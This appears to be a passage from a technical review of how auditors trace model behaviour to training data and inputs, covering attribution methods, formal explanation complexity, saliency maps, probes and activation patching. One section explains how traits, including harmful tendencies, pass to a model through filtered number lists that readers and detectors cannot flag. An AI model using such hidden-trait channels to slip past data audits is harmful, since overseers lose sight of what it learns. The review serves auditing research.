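Part of this decline may come from the methods working correctly. When fifty documents state the same fact, removing one changes very little, so a method that estimates the effect of single documents should give each a low score. But duplication can't explain why the other gradient methods never found more than 35% on this task, even with one document per fact.

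Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, the usual loss is −log p. Its gradient is related to that of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), by

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log(p/(1 − p)))

For a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the gradient of the log-odds. The tokens that the model has learned best, including the ones that state the fact, therefore contribute very little to the score compared with the rest of the document. In one test with irrelevant documents added, a simple gradient method found 1% of the right documents. Using the log-odds raised this to 35%, and also keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 100%.

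A score with the factor removed no longer estimates the effect of giving a document more weight in training, so better retrieval doesn't guarantee a better causal estimate. Retraining tests do give some support for removing it. On a separate set of real facts, the change improved the test results for every method the team tried, by up to 4.9 times.

An experiment on toxic language also suggests that whole documents are the wrong unit. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Coalson and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic output in a model with 160 million weights. Dropping the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. When the researchers instead penalised about 2% of the tokens during training,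 toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

Attribution methods often rank the same training documents differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text-comparison models, or shared words. The paper tested how well one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information. When they used different kinds, it exceeded 65% only between shared-word and text-comparison methods. Rank correlations between gradient and text-comparison methods were negligible.

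Even methods of the same kind can disagree about how to rank documents. Schoenegger and Roth report high prediction accuracy between simple gradient methods and the influence function, but negligible rank correlation. Their accuracy test fits a new prediction rule for each output, and the rule can learn to reverse a ranking, so accuracy would be perfect even if one method put the documents in exactly the opposite order to another. Most likely, the two methods rank documents in a similar order for some outputs and roughly the reverse for others. An auditor who switched between them could see the same passage go from most helpful to most harmful.

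Two gradient methods agreeing is weak confirmation, because they use the same information and often the same approximations. An auditor learns more when BM25 and a gradient method agree, which is less common, but this doesn't replace a test that changes the data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training text can influence a model's output without any visible connection to it, even a common theme, as Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the remaining lists. The original model named the owl about 12% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, and the fine-tuned copy did so more than 60% of the time. Harmful tendencies passed through number lists in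 the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The trait passed on reliably only when both models started from the same weights, and the reason is a matter of gradients. Suppose the teacher differs from the shared starting point by a small change in weights, Δ. Let J be the table of rates at which the outputs for some prompt change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, whatever the prompt is about. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The product of this change with Δ is

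η ‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any prompt at all moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst sideways. If Δ came from a gradient step that strengthened a trait, the student's step will also strengthen the trait or leave it unchanged, to first order.

A made-up model with no hidden layer shows the same thing. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0. The input is (1, 1) for the owl question and (1, 0) for a request for numbers. After training on the owl question, the teacher's weights are (1, 1), so it outputs 2 for that question and 1 for the request for numbers. A student trained only to output 1 for the request for numbers ends with weights of (1, 0). Its output for the owl question rises from 0 to 1, although it was never trained on that question. If another model represents the owl question as (0, 1), it can learn the same output for the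 request for numbers while its output for the owl question stays at 0.

Auditing the data by reading it will therefore fail. The number lists never mention owls, so readers and search tools have nothing to find, and the lists' effect depends on the weights of the model that learns from them. Cloud and colleagues found that language models couldn't reliably detect the trait in the data either. A gradient method could in principle find the connection, since the gradients for the two questions overlap in the example, but the effect is spread over thousands of lists, and each score might be too small to stand out. An auditor would do better to record which model generated each part of the data and compare models trained with and without that part.

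### Tracing internal units instead of outputs

The influence function can also be used to study a unit inside the network. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) does this by replacing the test loss with a measure of how strongly the unit performs its function. One of the units studied was the induction head, which helps a model continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", the induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next.

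In Pythia, a family of small language models, removing or adding a small share of the highest-scoring training examples changed how these units developed, while doing the same with random examples did not. Repetitive, structured text such as LaTeX and XML code was particularly important. Changing the data and retraining the models gives better causal evidence than a ranking alone. An auditor could use this approach to trace an error to the unit that produced it, and then trace the unit to the training data, but any mistake in identifying the unit would carry over to the second step.

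### When the training data is secret

Almost all methods for tracing a model's errors to its training text require the training data. Without it, an outside auditor can't search the text, compute gradients for its passages, or retrain the model with one source removed. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, point out that commercial services don't disclose what they trained on. Finding a model's answer on the public web doesn't show that the model learned it there, since the page may never have been in the training data.

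Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. In the European Commission's template, providers list the main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the largest 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies give a shorter list. An auditor could use such a summary to find out whether a developer had drawn heavily on a particular website, but not which of its pages remained after filtering or when the model processed them during training.

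An auditor could instead study an open model such as OLMo and hope that the results carry over. Lee and colleagues' comparison of training runs suggests that results about broad kinds of text might carry over, but results about single passages probably would not.

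## Which parts of the input decided the output, and how layers make this harder to compute

An auditor needs only the finished model to find which parts of an input decided an output. If the model has no hidden layer, a few sums give an exact answer. A single hidden layer can make exact answers impractical to compute, but the evidence that further layers make them even harder to compute is much narrower. Many auditors instead use gradients, which take little computation at any depth but can score an input as zero even though it changed the output.

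### How one hidden unit makes inputs interact

In a linear score, each input contributes its weight times its value, and the contributions add up to the score. In the earlier toy risk score a − 2s, a is the patient's age in decades above fifty and s is 1 if the patient has asthma. For an eighty-year-old with asthma, age contributes 3 and asthma contributes −2, so the score is 1. Asthma contributes −2 for every patient who has it.

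If the sum now passes through one hidden unit, the score becomes max(0, a − 2s). A sixty-year-old with asthma scores 0. Removing the asthma raises the score to 1, so asthma seems to contribute −1. Setting the age back to fifty leaves the score at 0, so age seems to contribute nothing. These contributions add up to −1, even though the patient scores the same as a fifty-year-old without asthma.

If we start from that fifty-year-old and add one fact at a time, each fact's contribution depends on the order. Adding age first gives +1 for age and then −1 for asthma, while adding asthma first gives 0 for both. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages over all the orders and gives +0.5 for age and −0.5 for asthma. This is a reasonable convention, but computing it exactly may require evaluating the model on every subset of the inputs, and twenty inputs have more than a million subsets.

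### Two questions with exact answers

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study questions that don't require splitting the credit. They consider models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. For a given case, an auditor can ask for:

- the smallest change, meaning the fewest inputs that have to flip for the output to flip;
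- the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of inputs whose current values guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are.

Answers of this kind are conditions rather than scores, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) argues that people often find scores hard to interpret.

Consider a made-up perceptron, which is a linear score with a cut-off and no hidden layer. It labels a patient "high risk" if this score is at least zero:

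3 × old + 2 × fever + 1 × low blood pressure − 4 × asthma − 1.5

An old patient with fever, asthma and normal blood pressure scores −0.5, so the model wrongly labels the patient "low risk". We can find the smallest change that corrects the label by ranking the inputs by how much flipping each one would raise the score: asthma (4), blood pressure (1), fever (−2) and age (−3). Flipping asthma is enough, so the smallest change is one input.

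The same list gives the smallest sufficient reason, which we find by fixing inputs from the top until the score stays below zero even if the rest take the values that raise it most. Asthma alone is not enough, because an old patient with fever, asthma and low blood pressure scores 0.5, but asthma and normal blood pressure together are enough. The model therefore labels every asthmatic patient with normal blood pressure "low risk", whatever their age or temperature, and a doctor could judge that rule without knowing anything about the model.

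With hidden layers, one sorted list no longer works, because flipping one input changes how much the others matter. An auditor may have to try combinations. For 1,000 inputs, that takes 1,000 runs for single flips, 499,500 for pairs and about 166 million for triples. Barceló and colleagues prove how hard each question is in the worst case:

| Question | Perceptron | Decision tree | Network with hidden layers |
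|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set of inputs sufficient? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many cases get a "yes"? | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed answer is easy to check (here, by flipping the inputs and running the network), but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, a single counterexample disproves the claim, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm a true claim in every case. Finding the smallest sufficient reason belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy,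 because there are many candidate sets and even checking one is coNP-complete.

Hidden layers add this difficulty because their units can compute logical operations. For inputs of 0 or 1, the unit max(0, 1 − x) computes NOT, and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes AND. A network can therefore contain any logical formula, and deciding whether any change to the input flips the output can be as hard as deciding whether the formula can be true.

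The last row of the table shows why a single measure is not enough to rank the models. Exact counting is as hard for perceptrons as for deep networks, and easier for decision trees. But Barceló and colleagues show that approximate counting is possible in polynomial time for perceptrons and not, under standard assumptions, for deep networks.

### After the first hidden layer

The complexity classes in the table are the same for shallow and deep networks, because the hardness proofs need only a small, fixed number of layers. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, later proved that finding small sufficient reasons is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. The problem remains intractable even when the network is guaranteed to have few layers, few outputs and small weights. Replacing a fifty-layer network with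 one that has a single hidden layer therefore doesn't guarantee an auditor an easier search for small sufficient reasons.

Barceló and colleagues do distinguish shallow from deep networks by how hard it is to find the smallest change, using parameterised complexity. This theory considers the size of the problem and, separately, one other number, which here is the number k of inputs that may flip. Some NP-complete problems have methods that take time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size, which is practical for small k even when the problem is large. Others probably have no method of this kind. Researchers sort these harder problems into levels, and Barceló and colleagues use levels based on circuits of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Roughly, problems at level t correspond to circuits t gates deep.

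They prove that for networks with 3t + 3 layers, counting the output layer, finding the smallest change is at least as hard as anything at level t and no harder than level 3t + 7. The problem is therefore at level 10 or below for networks with 6 layers (t = 1), and at level 11 or above for networks with 36 layers (t = 11). This makes it strictly harder for 36 layers than for 6 if each level is harder than the one before, which researchers believe but haven't proved. The proof also requires that the number of digits in each weight grow at most logarithmically with the number of units.

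This supports the common belief about depth, but only for large differences in the number of layers. The general result compares networks with 3t + 3 layers to networks with 9t + 27. With t = 3, it shows that the smallest change is easier to find in networks with 12 layers than in networks with 54. It doesn't compare 12 layers with 20, or show that each added layer makes the smallest change harder to find.

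All these results concern the worst case. A class of networks counts as hard if it contains some hard networks, and the proofs construct such networks from graph problems and logical formulas. Training may rarely produce similar networks. In a trained network, one input might dominate the output, and a simple search would then find the smallest change at once. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation. Adolfi and colleagues defend it by citing experiments that suggest real problems are at least as hard, but those experiments mostly concern searches for groups of internal units rather than inputs. A fast algorithm also doesn't guarantee a useful answer, since the smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron with 10,000 inputs could contain 5,000 of them.

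### One decision or every decision

An auditor may also want to know which inputs a model ever uses, for instance to check that it ignores gender. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares questions about one decision with questions about all possible decisions. It defines a global sufficient reason as a set of inputs that determines the output in every case. Inputs outside the smallest such set never affect the output.

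The perceptron loses its advantage on these global questions, because checking a global sufficient reason and finding the smallest one are both coNP-complete with or without hidden layers. In the risk model above, low blood pressure raises the score by 1, so it changes the output only if the other inputs leave the score below the cut-off by 1 or less. Of the eight combinations of age, fever and asthma, only an old patient with both fever and asthma meets this condition. A model with 40 inputs has about 550 billion combinations of the other 39, and no known method avoids a very long search in every case.

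In networks with hidden layers, the global version of the smallest sufficient reason is easier to compute than the local one. Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has exactly one global sufficient reason from which no input can be dropped, while a single decision can have exponentially many. An auditor can therefore find the global set by testing each input once, though each test can take a long time. The tests use a neural network verifier, a program that proves or disproves claims about all possible input values.

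Testing whether flipping a given input changes the output in every case takes polynomial time for a perceptron but is coNP-complete for a network with hidden layers. To test a single case, the auditor can flip the input and run either model once more.

An auditor studying one decision can settle for a sufficient reason that may not be the smallest. The auditor starts with all the inputs and tries removing them one at a time, leaving an input out only if the remaining ones still guarantee the output. The result depends on the order of removal, and each check is coNP-complete for a network. Requiring only a probable guarantee doesn't necessarily make the problem easier. *Unifying Formal Explanations* cites a proof by Arenas and colleagues (2022) that the probabilistic version is NP-hard even for decision trees, for which the exact version takes polynomial time.

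### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient methods avoid the search. If S(x) is the model's score for an input x, the simplest explanation is the gradient with respect to the input:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

The gradient of the score with respect to the input gives the rate at which the score changes as each part of the input changes slightly. Colouring each pixel of an image by this rate produces a saliency map. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

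For a linear score, the gradient is the list of weights, and multiplying each weight by its input gives that input's exact contribution. In a network, the gradient describes only how the score responds to very small changes in the input. If a small change leaves a hidden unit switched off, the gradient through that unit is zero, even if a larger change would switch it on.

Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x̄, an input that represents the absence of information, to x:

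IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

The resulting contributions add up to S(x) − S(x̄). In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over points on the line.

The table applies these methods to asthma in the score max(0, a − 2s). "Effect" is the change in the score from adding asthma to a patient of that age.

| Patient with asthma, aged | Effect of asthma | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients, baseline aged fifty without asthma | Integrated gradients, baseline of same age without asthma |
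|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 60 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the sixty-year-old, integrated gradients miss asthma completely when the baseline is a healthy fifty-year-old, the most natural choice. Age and asthma both increase along the line from that baseline, and a − 2s is negative all the way, so the unit never switches on. If the baseline is instead the same patient without asthma, the unit is on for the first half of the line, and the method gives the right answer. The explanation of a score therefore depends on the comparison, so an auditor should choose the baseline to match the question and report it with the scores.

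### Why gradients become noisy with depth

In a deep network, two similar inputs can have unrelated gradients. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) trace this to depth in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They fed 256 evenly spaced values of a single input into untrained networks with 200 units in each hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. In a 24-layer network, the gradient looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

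Their explanation involves counting paths through the network. The gradient is a sum over all the paths to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is on, and nothing otherwise. For a typical pair of inputs, each input switches on half of the units in a layer, and a quarter of the units are on for both. After L layers, a fraction (1/2)ᴸ of the paths is active for one input and (1/4)ᴸ for both. The weights on different paths are uncorrelated before training, so the correlation between the two gradients is the share of active paths that the inputs have in common:

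(1/4)ᴸ / (1/2)ᴸ = 1/2ᴸ

That is 0.5 for one layer and about 0.001 for ten. Width doesn't appear in the formula, so this is a clearer effect of depth than any in the influence function experiments. But the effect requires non-linear units, because a linear network of any depth has the same gradient everywhere.

Skip connections greatly reduce the problem. They add a layer's input to its output, so the signal has a path that no unit can switch off. On their own, they raise the correlation to (3/4)ᴸ, or about 0.06 for ten layers. When they are combined with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals within each batch of examples, the correlation falls roughly as 1/(β√L), where β is a factor that scales down what each layer adds. For a 100-layer network, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. Without skip connections, the correlation at that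 depth is indistinguishable from zero. Two networks of the same depth can therefore have very different levels of gradient noise.

They also removed the noise from deep networks without adding skip connections, by choosing starting weights that make the network compute a linear function at first. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks up to 198 layers deep. Ordinary networks became steadily less accurate with depth, while those with the chosen starting weights did about as well as networks with skip connections.

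The theory applies only before training, so it doesn't show that saliency maps of trained deep networks are noise. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the gradients to become less noisy as training proceeds, and they studied gradients for their role in training, not in explanations. An auditor can check a particular case by making tiny changes to the input and seeing whether the same parts still rank as most important. SmoothGrad, a common remedy for noisy maps, averages the explanation over many copies of the input with random noise added. This helps only if the copies' gradients have something in common, because otherwise averaging mostly cancels them out.

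### Testing whether a map depends on the model

A saliency map can look convincing and have almost nothing to do with what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing the weights of trained image networks, including Inception v3, with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. They compared the map at each stage with the original, because a map that helps to debug a network should change when the network no longer works.

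The maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each hidden unit, produced nearly the same maps even after every layer was randomized. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

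For integrated gradients, the rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights, but only when the comparison kept the plus and minus signs. Without them, the map stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization. The method multiplies by the input, so the input's shape shows through whatever the weights are. Someone looking at the picture could easily mistake it for an explanation of the trained network.

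In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on them. These networks had memorised the labels and did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in a handwritten image, as if the network had learned to recognise it. Integrated gradients also kept the shape of the digit, though many of the attributions changed sign.

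*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that these results depend on the images. If an image contains one object on a plain background, maps from a trained and a random network may look alike because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper tested images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to label the digit and another to label the shape. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network and gave visibly different maps for a random network. Guided backpropagation maps can therefore depend on what a network has learned, but an auditor can't rely on this for ordinary photographs, where the method failed the original test.

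*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the backward pass unmodified responded to random weights, but cautioned that results may depend on how those weights are drawn. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes shuffling a layer's trained weights as an alternative to drawing new ones.

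Passing the test is weak evidence that a map is right. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image transformer, found that the maps changed greatly, and took this as a sign that they highlight what the model uses. That inference is too strong, because a map of meaningless numbers computed from the weights would change just as much. Adebayo and colleagues proposed the tests only for rejecting methods.

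### Finding a fault with an explanation

A more direct test is to plant a fault in a model and see whether explanations reveal it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) did this with four kinds of fault. The explanations revealed the fault when the backgrounds of the training images gave away the label. They did not reliably distinguish mislabelled training examples from correctly labelled ones. Methods that trace predictions back to training examples, such as TracIn, seem better suited to that task. The other two faults were randomised weights and test images of a kind the model had not been trained on. In some settings, the explanation maps for these unfamiliar images looked much like those from a model trained on such images, so they could mislead an auditor.

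The results with people were worse. Participants in the study failed to identify faulty models from the explanations and relied mainly on the models' predictions. Earlier experiments by other researchers had cast doubt on whether such explanations help people correct errors or do their tasks better.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) evaluates explanation methods to help choose better ones before anyone relies on them. It tests whether an explanation changes in step with a known, gradual change in the model or data. In a model with a planted spurious correlation, a version of integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input did best on these tests. This is useful evidence about the method, but it doesn't show that people using it will notice the correlation.

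In most of these tests, the researchers already know the fault. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) argues that identifying a misleading signal nobody suspects is harder. It also describes earlier work in which influence functions and input gradients led to similar conclusions about a language model's reliance on quirks of its dataset, so combining the two kinds of tracing may help.

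In the pneumonia case, an auditor who saw asthma near the top of a list of important inputs might well approve the model, since asthma ought to matter to a patient with pneumonia. But the model wrongly treats asthma as lowering the risk, and software that displays only the size of each score hides this. Changing the asthma entry from yes to no and rerunning the model would show the predicted risk going up instead of down.

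## When an explanation shows a cause and when only a correlation

Changing the asthma entry and rerunning a risk model shows how asthma affects the predicted risk. It doesn't show how asthma affects patients, or which internal step carried the effect. People often confuse three claims that need different evidence:

- *A feature goes with the outcome in the world.* Among patients with pneumonia, those with asthma died less often. Hospital records can establish this without any model.
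- *The model relies on the feature.* The model gives a patient a lower risk because the asthma entry is "yes". To establish this, an auditor has to change something and measure the result, or read it from a sufficiently simple model.
- *An internal signal goes with the output.* Some hidden unit is active whenever the model predicts low risk. This is only a correlation until someone changes the unit and the output changes too.

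None of these claims implies either of the others. For example, a feature can predict the outcome even if the model doesn't use it, and a unit's activation can correlate with the output without affecting it.

### A shortcut in patient records and one in X-rays

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the mid-1990s project behind the pneumonia case. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset their AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still considered the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. A separate system that learned readable rules had learned one saying that asthma lowers risk, and the team assumed that the networks had learned this too. The team knew how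 to fix the asthma problem, but not how to find similar problems that nobody had noticed.

Caruana and colleagues write that the neural networks had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern, while Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, says only that they "probably" had. Both claims are inferences from the data and from another model. Flipping the asthma entry for a few hundred patients and rerunning the networks would have directly tested whether they had learned the pattern.

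Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with 46 inputs on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. The model used only ten pairs, so a doctor could look through every term. The asthma term lowered the predicted risk. Reading the terms is enough to establish what this kind of model relies on, because they are the whole calculation. The AUC was 0.858, slightly above the 0.843 for logistic regression on the same data, so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy.

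An expert can set the asthma term to zero, but other inputs may carry part of the same pattern. Chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The model gave a lower risk to patients who had no blood urea nitrogen test, probably because doctors don't usually order the test for people who look healthy. The terms show what the model relies on, but explaining why a pattern exists requires knowing how hospitals work. Whether the pattern is a fault also depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) considers the original model good for health insurers, who presumably want to predict deaths under the care patients actually get, but thinks it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

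*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar shortcut in a much deeper model. The researchers trained DenseNet-121, an image network with about 120 layers and 7 million weights, on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two sites together, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking the X-rays from the first two sites by site alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

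A second network, trained to identify the hospital, did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. The hospital was correlated with pneumonia in the data, and a network could identify it from the image, but neither fact shows that the pneumonia model relied on it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients. Each set had half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only the difference between the two hospitals' pneumonia rates.

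| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both sites | AUC on X-rays from Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at each training hospital, the model scored about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on X-rays from the training hospitals. When the rates differed, its score rose at the training hospitals, but the gain didn't carry over to Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the rise at the training hospitals is clear. This is good causal evidence that training on unequal rates produces models that rely on which hospital an X-ray came from. It doesn't establish that the hospital decided the prediction for any particular X-ray.

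Removing this shortcut would be much harder than editing the asthma term. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. An auditor who covered the token and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the hospital didn't matter. The network's depth is only part of the difficulty. The patient records had an entry labelled "asthma", but the X-rays were grids of 50,176 pixels with no entry for the hospital, so even a linear model trained on them would have no hospital term to edit.

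### What a probe can read and what the network uses

A probe is a small model that predicts a property from a network's internal activations. To look for gender in a language model, an investigator runs the model on many sentences, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to predict the gender of each sentence's subject. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the activations differ systematically with gender, but later layers may not use that difference.

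*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) constructs an extreme case, a language model with one extra unit whose value is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. A probe could read gender perfectly from this unit, but deleting it would never change an output because it has no outgoing weights.

A powerful probe may memorise a link between activations and labels that has little to do with how the network works. One precaution is to measure how well the same probe can learn arbitrary labels. But according to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025), researchers never settled how powerful a probe should be. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, because a linear probe can miss a property that the network encodes non-linearly.

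To find out whether the network uses the property, an investigator can remove it and let the remaining layers run. If a linear probe reads the property along a direction w of length 1, the simplest removal is

h ← h − (w · h)w

where h is the list of activations. This deletes whatever h contains along w. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this in BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They repeated the step with new probes until linear probes could no longer read the property, measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words, and compared this with the damage from deleting random directions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much its removal mattered. The method leaves any non-linear traces in place and can delete other information that shares the same directions, so even this test doesn't isolate a property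 perfectly.

### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another run, which avoids having to find a direction for the property first. Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), use a version called causal tracing to look for the place where a language model recalls a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

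1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The software saves the activations at every layer and every token.
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the embeddings of the words "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. The software repeats the corrupted run, but at one layer and one token it overwrites the activation with the saved clean value. The later layers then compute as usual.
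4. The investigator calculates how much of the lost probability comes back.

The normalised effect is

(p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

A value of 0 means the replacement did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the answer. If a replacement raised the probability to 0.462, for example, the effect would be 0.461/0.922, or 0.5.

This effect is causal because it comes from an intervention, unlike a probe's accuracy. But it is specific to the pair of runs being compared. If the second run used a prompt about the Eiffel Tower instead of random noise, patching would show what makes the model answer "Seattle" rather than "Paris", and the important activations might be different. The location can also be less precise than it looks, because investigators often restore several neighbouring layers at once, ten in the Space Needle example and five in most of the experiments by Hase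 and colleagues.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

An internal signal can affect the output directly and through later units that respond to it. Let y be the output, a the signal, and m(a) the value of a later unit that depends on it. When an investigator changes the signal from a to a′, there are three effects to measure:

- total effect: y(a′, m(a′)) − y(a, m(a))
- direct effect: y(a′, m(a)) − y(a, m(a))
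- indirect effect: y(a, m(a′)) − y(a, m(a))

An investigator measures the total effect of a change by letting later units respond to it, the direct effect by holding those units at their original values, and the indirect effect by passing the change only to those units. In a non-linear network, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total.

Suppose that a network's output is the larger of two internal signals, a and b, both equal to 3. A network can compute this as

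y = a + m, where m = max(0, b − a)

| Signals | a | b | m | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both present | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| a removed | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| b removed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either a or m alone doesn't change the output, but removing both reduces it to 0. An auditor who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Removing a has a direct effect of −3, because the output would drop from 3 to 0 if m stayed at 0. It also has an indirect effect of +3, because it switches m on. These effects cancel, so the total effect is zero.

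If we start instead from the run with both signals removed, restoring either a or b alone brings the output back to 3, so each signal is sufficient but not necessary. Causal tracing restores activations, so it can find both signals, but a large effect doesn't mean that the model would have failed without that activation. An auditor who wants to know whether a signal was necessary has to remove it, first alone and then together with its likely backups.

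### More layers, more backups and more routes

This masking can't occur in the score of a network with one hidden layer. The hidden units don't receive one another's outputs, so removing one doesn't change the others' outputs. The score is a weighted sum of the units, so removing two changes it by exactly the sum of their separate effects. The label may still not show an effect. If two units each add 3 to the score and the cut-off is 2, removing either leaves the label unchanged, but an auditor can see the effect in the score. The network in the table needs a second hidden layer, whatever its number of weights, because m takes its input from a and b.

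*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports compensation of this kind in a real language model. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout (randomly disabling units during training), which would have been an obvious explanation. Their simplified model is y = x + f(x, u), where x normally equals u. The later layer outputs f = 0 when x equals u, and f = u if someone changes x. Setting x to zero therefore leaves y at u, so the total effect is zero. The total effect would also be zero if the later layer always erased the signal, with f = −x, but then y would always be zero. An auditor who sees only that the output didn't change can't tell whether the disabled layer is unused, is backed up by a later layer, or normally has its signal erased by one.

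More layers also create more routes from input to output. With skip connections, a route can go through or around each block, so L blocks give up to 2ᴸ routes, which is 8 for three blocks and about 268 million for 28. Depth multiplies the routes through individual units too. Thirty hidden units give 30 routes from each input to the output if they are in one layer, and 1,000 if they are in three fully connected layers of ten.

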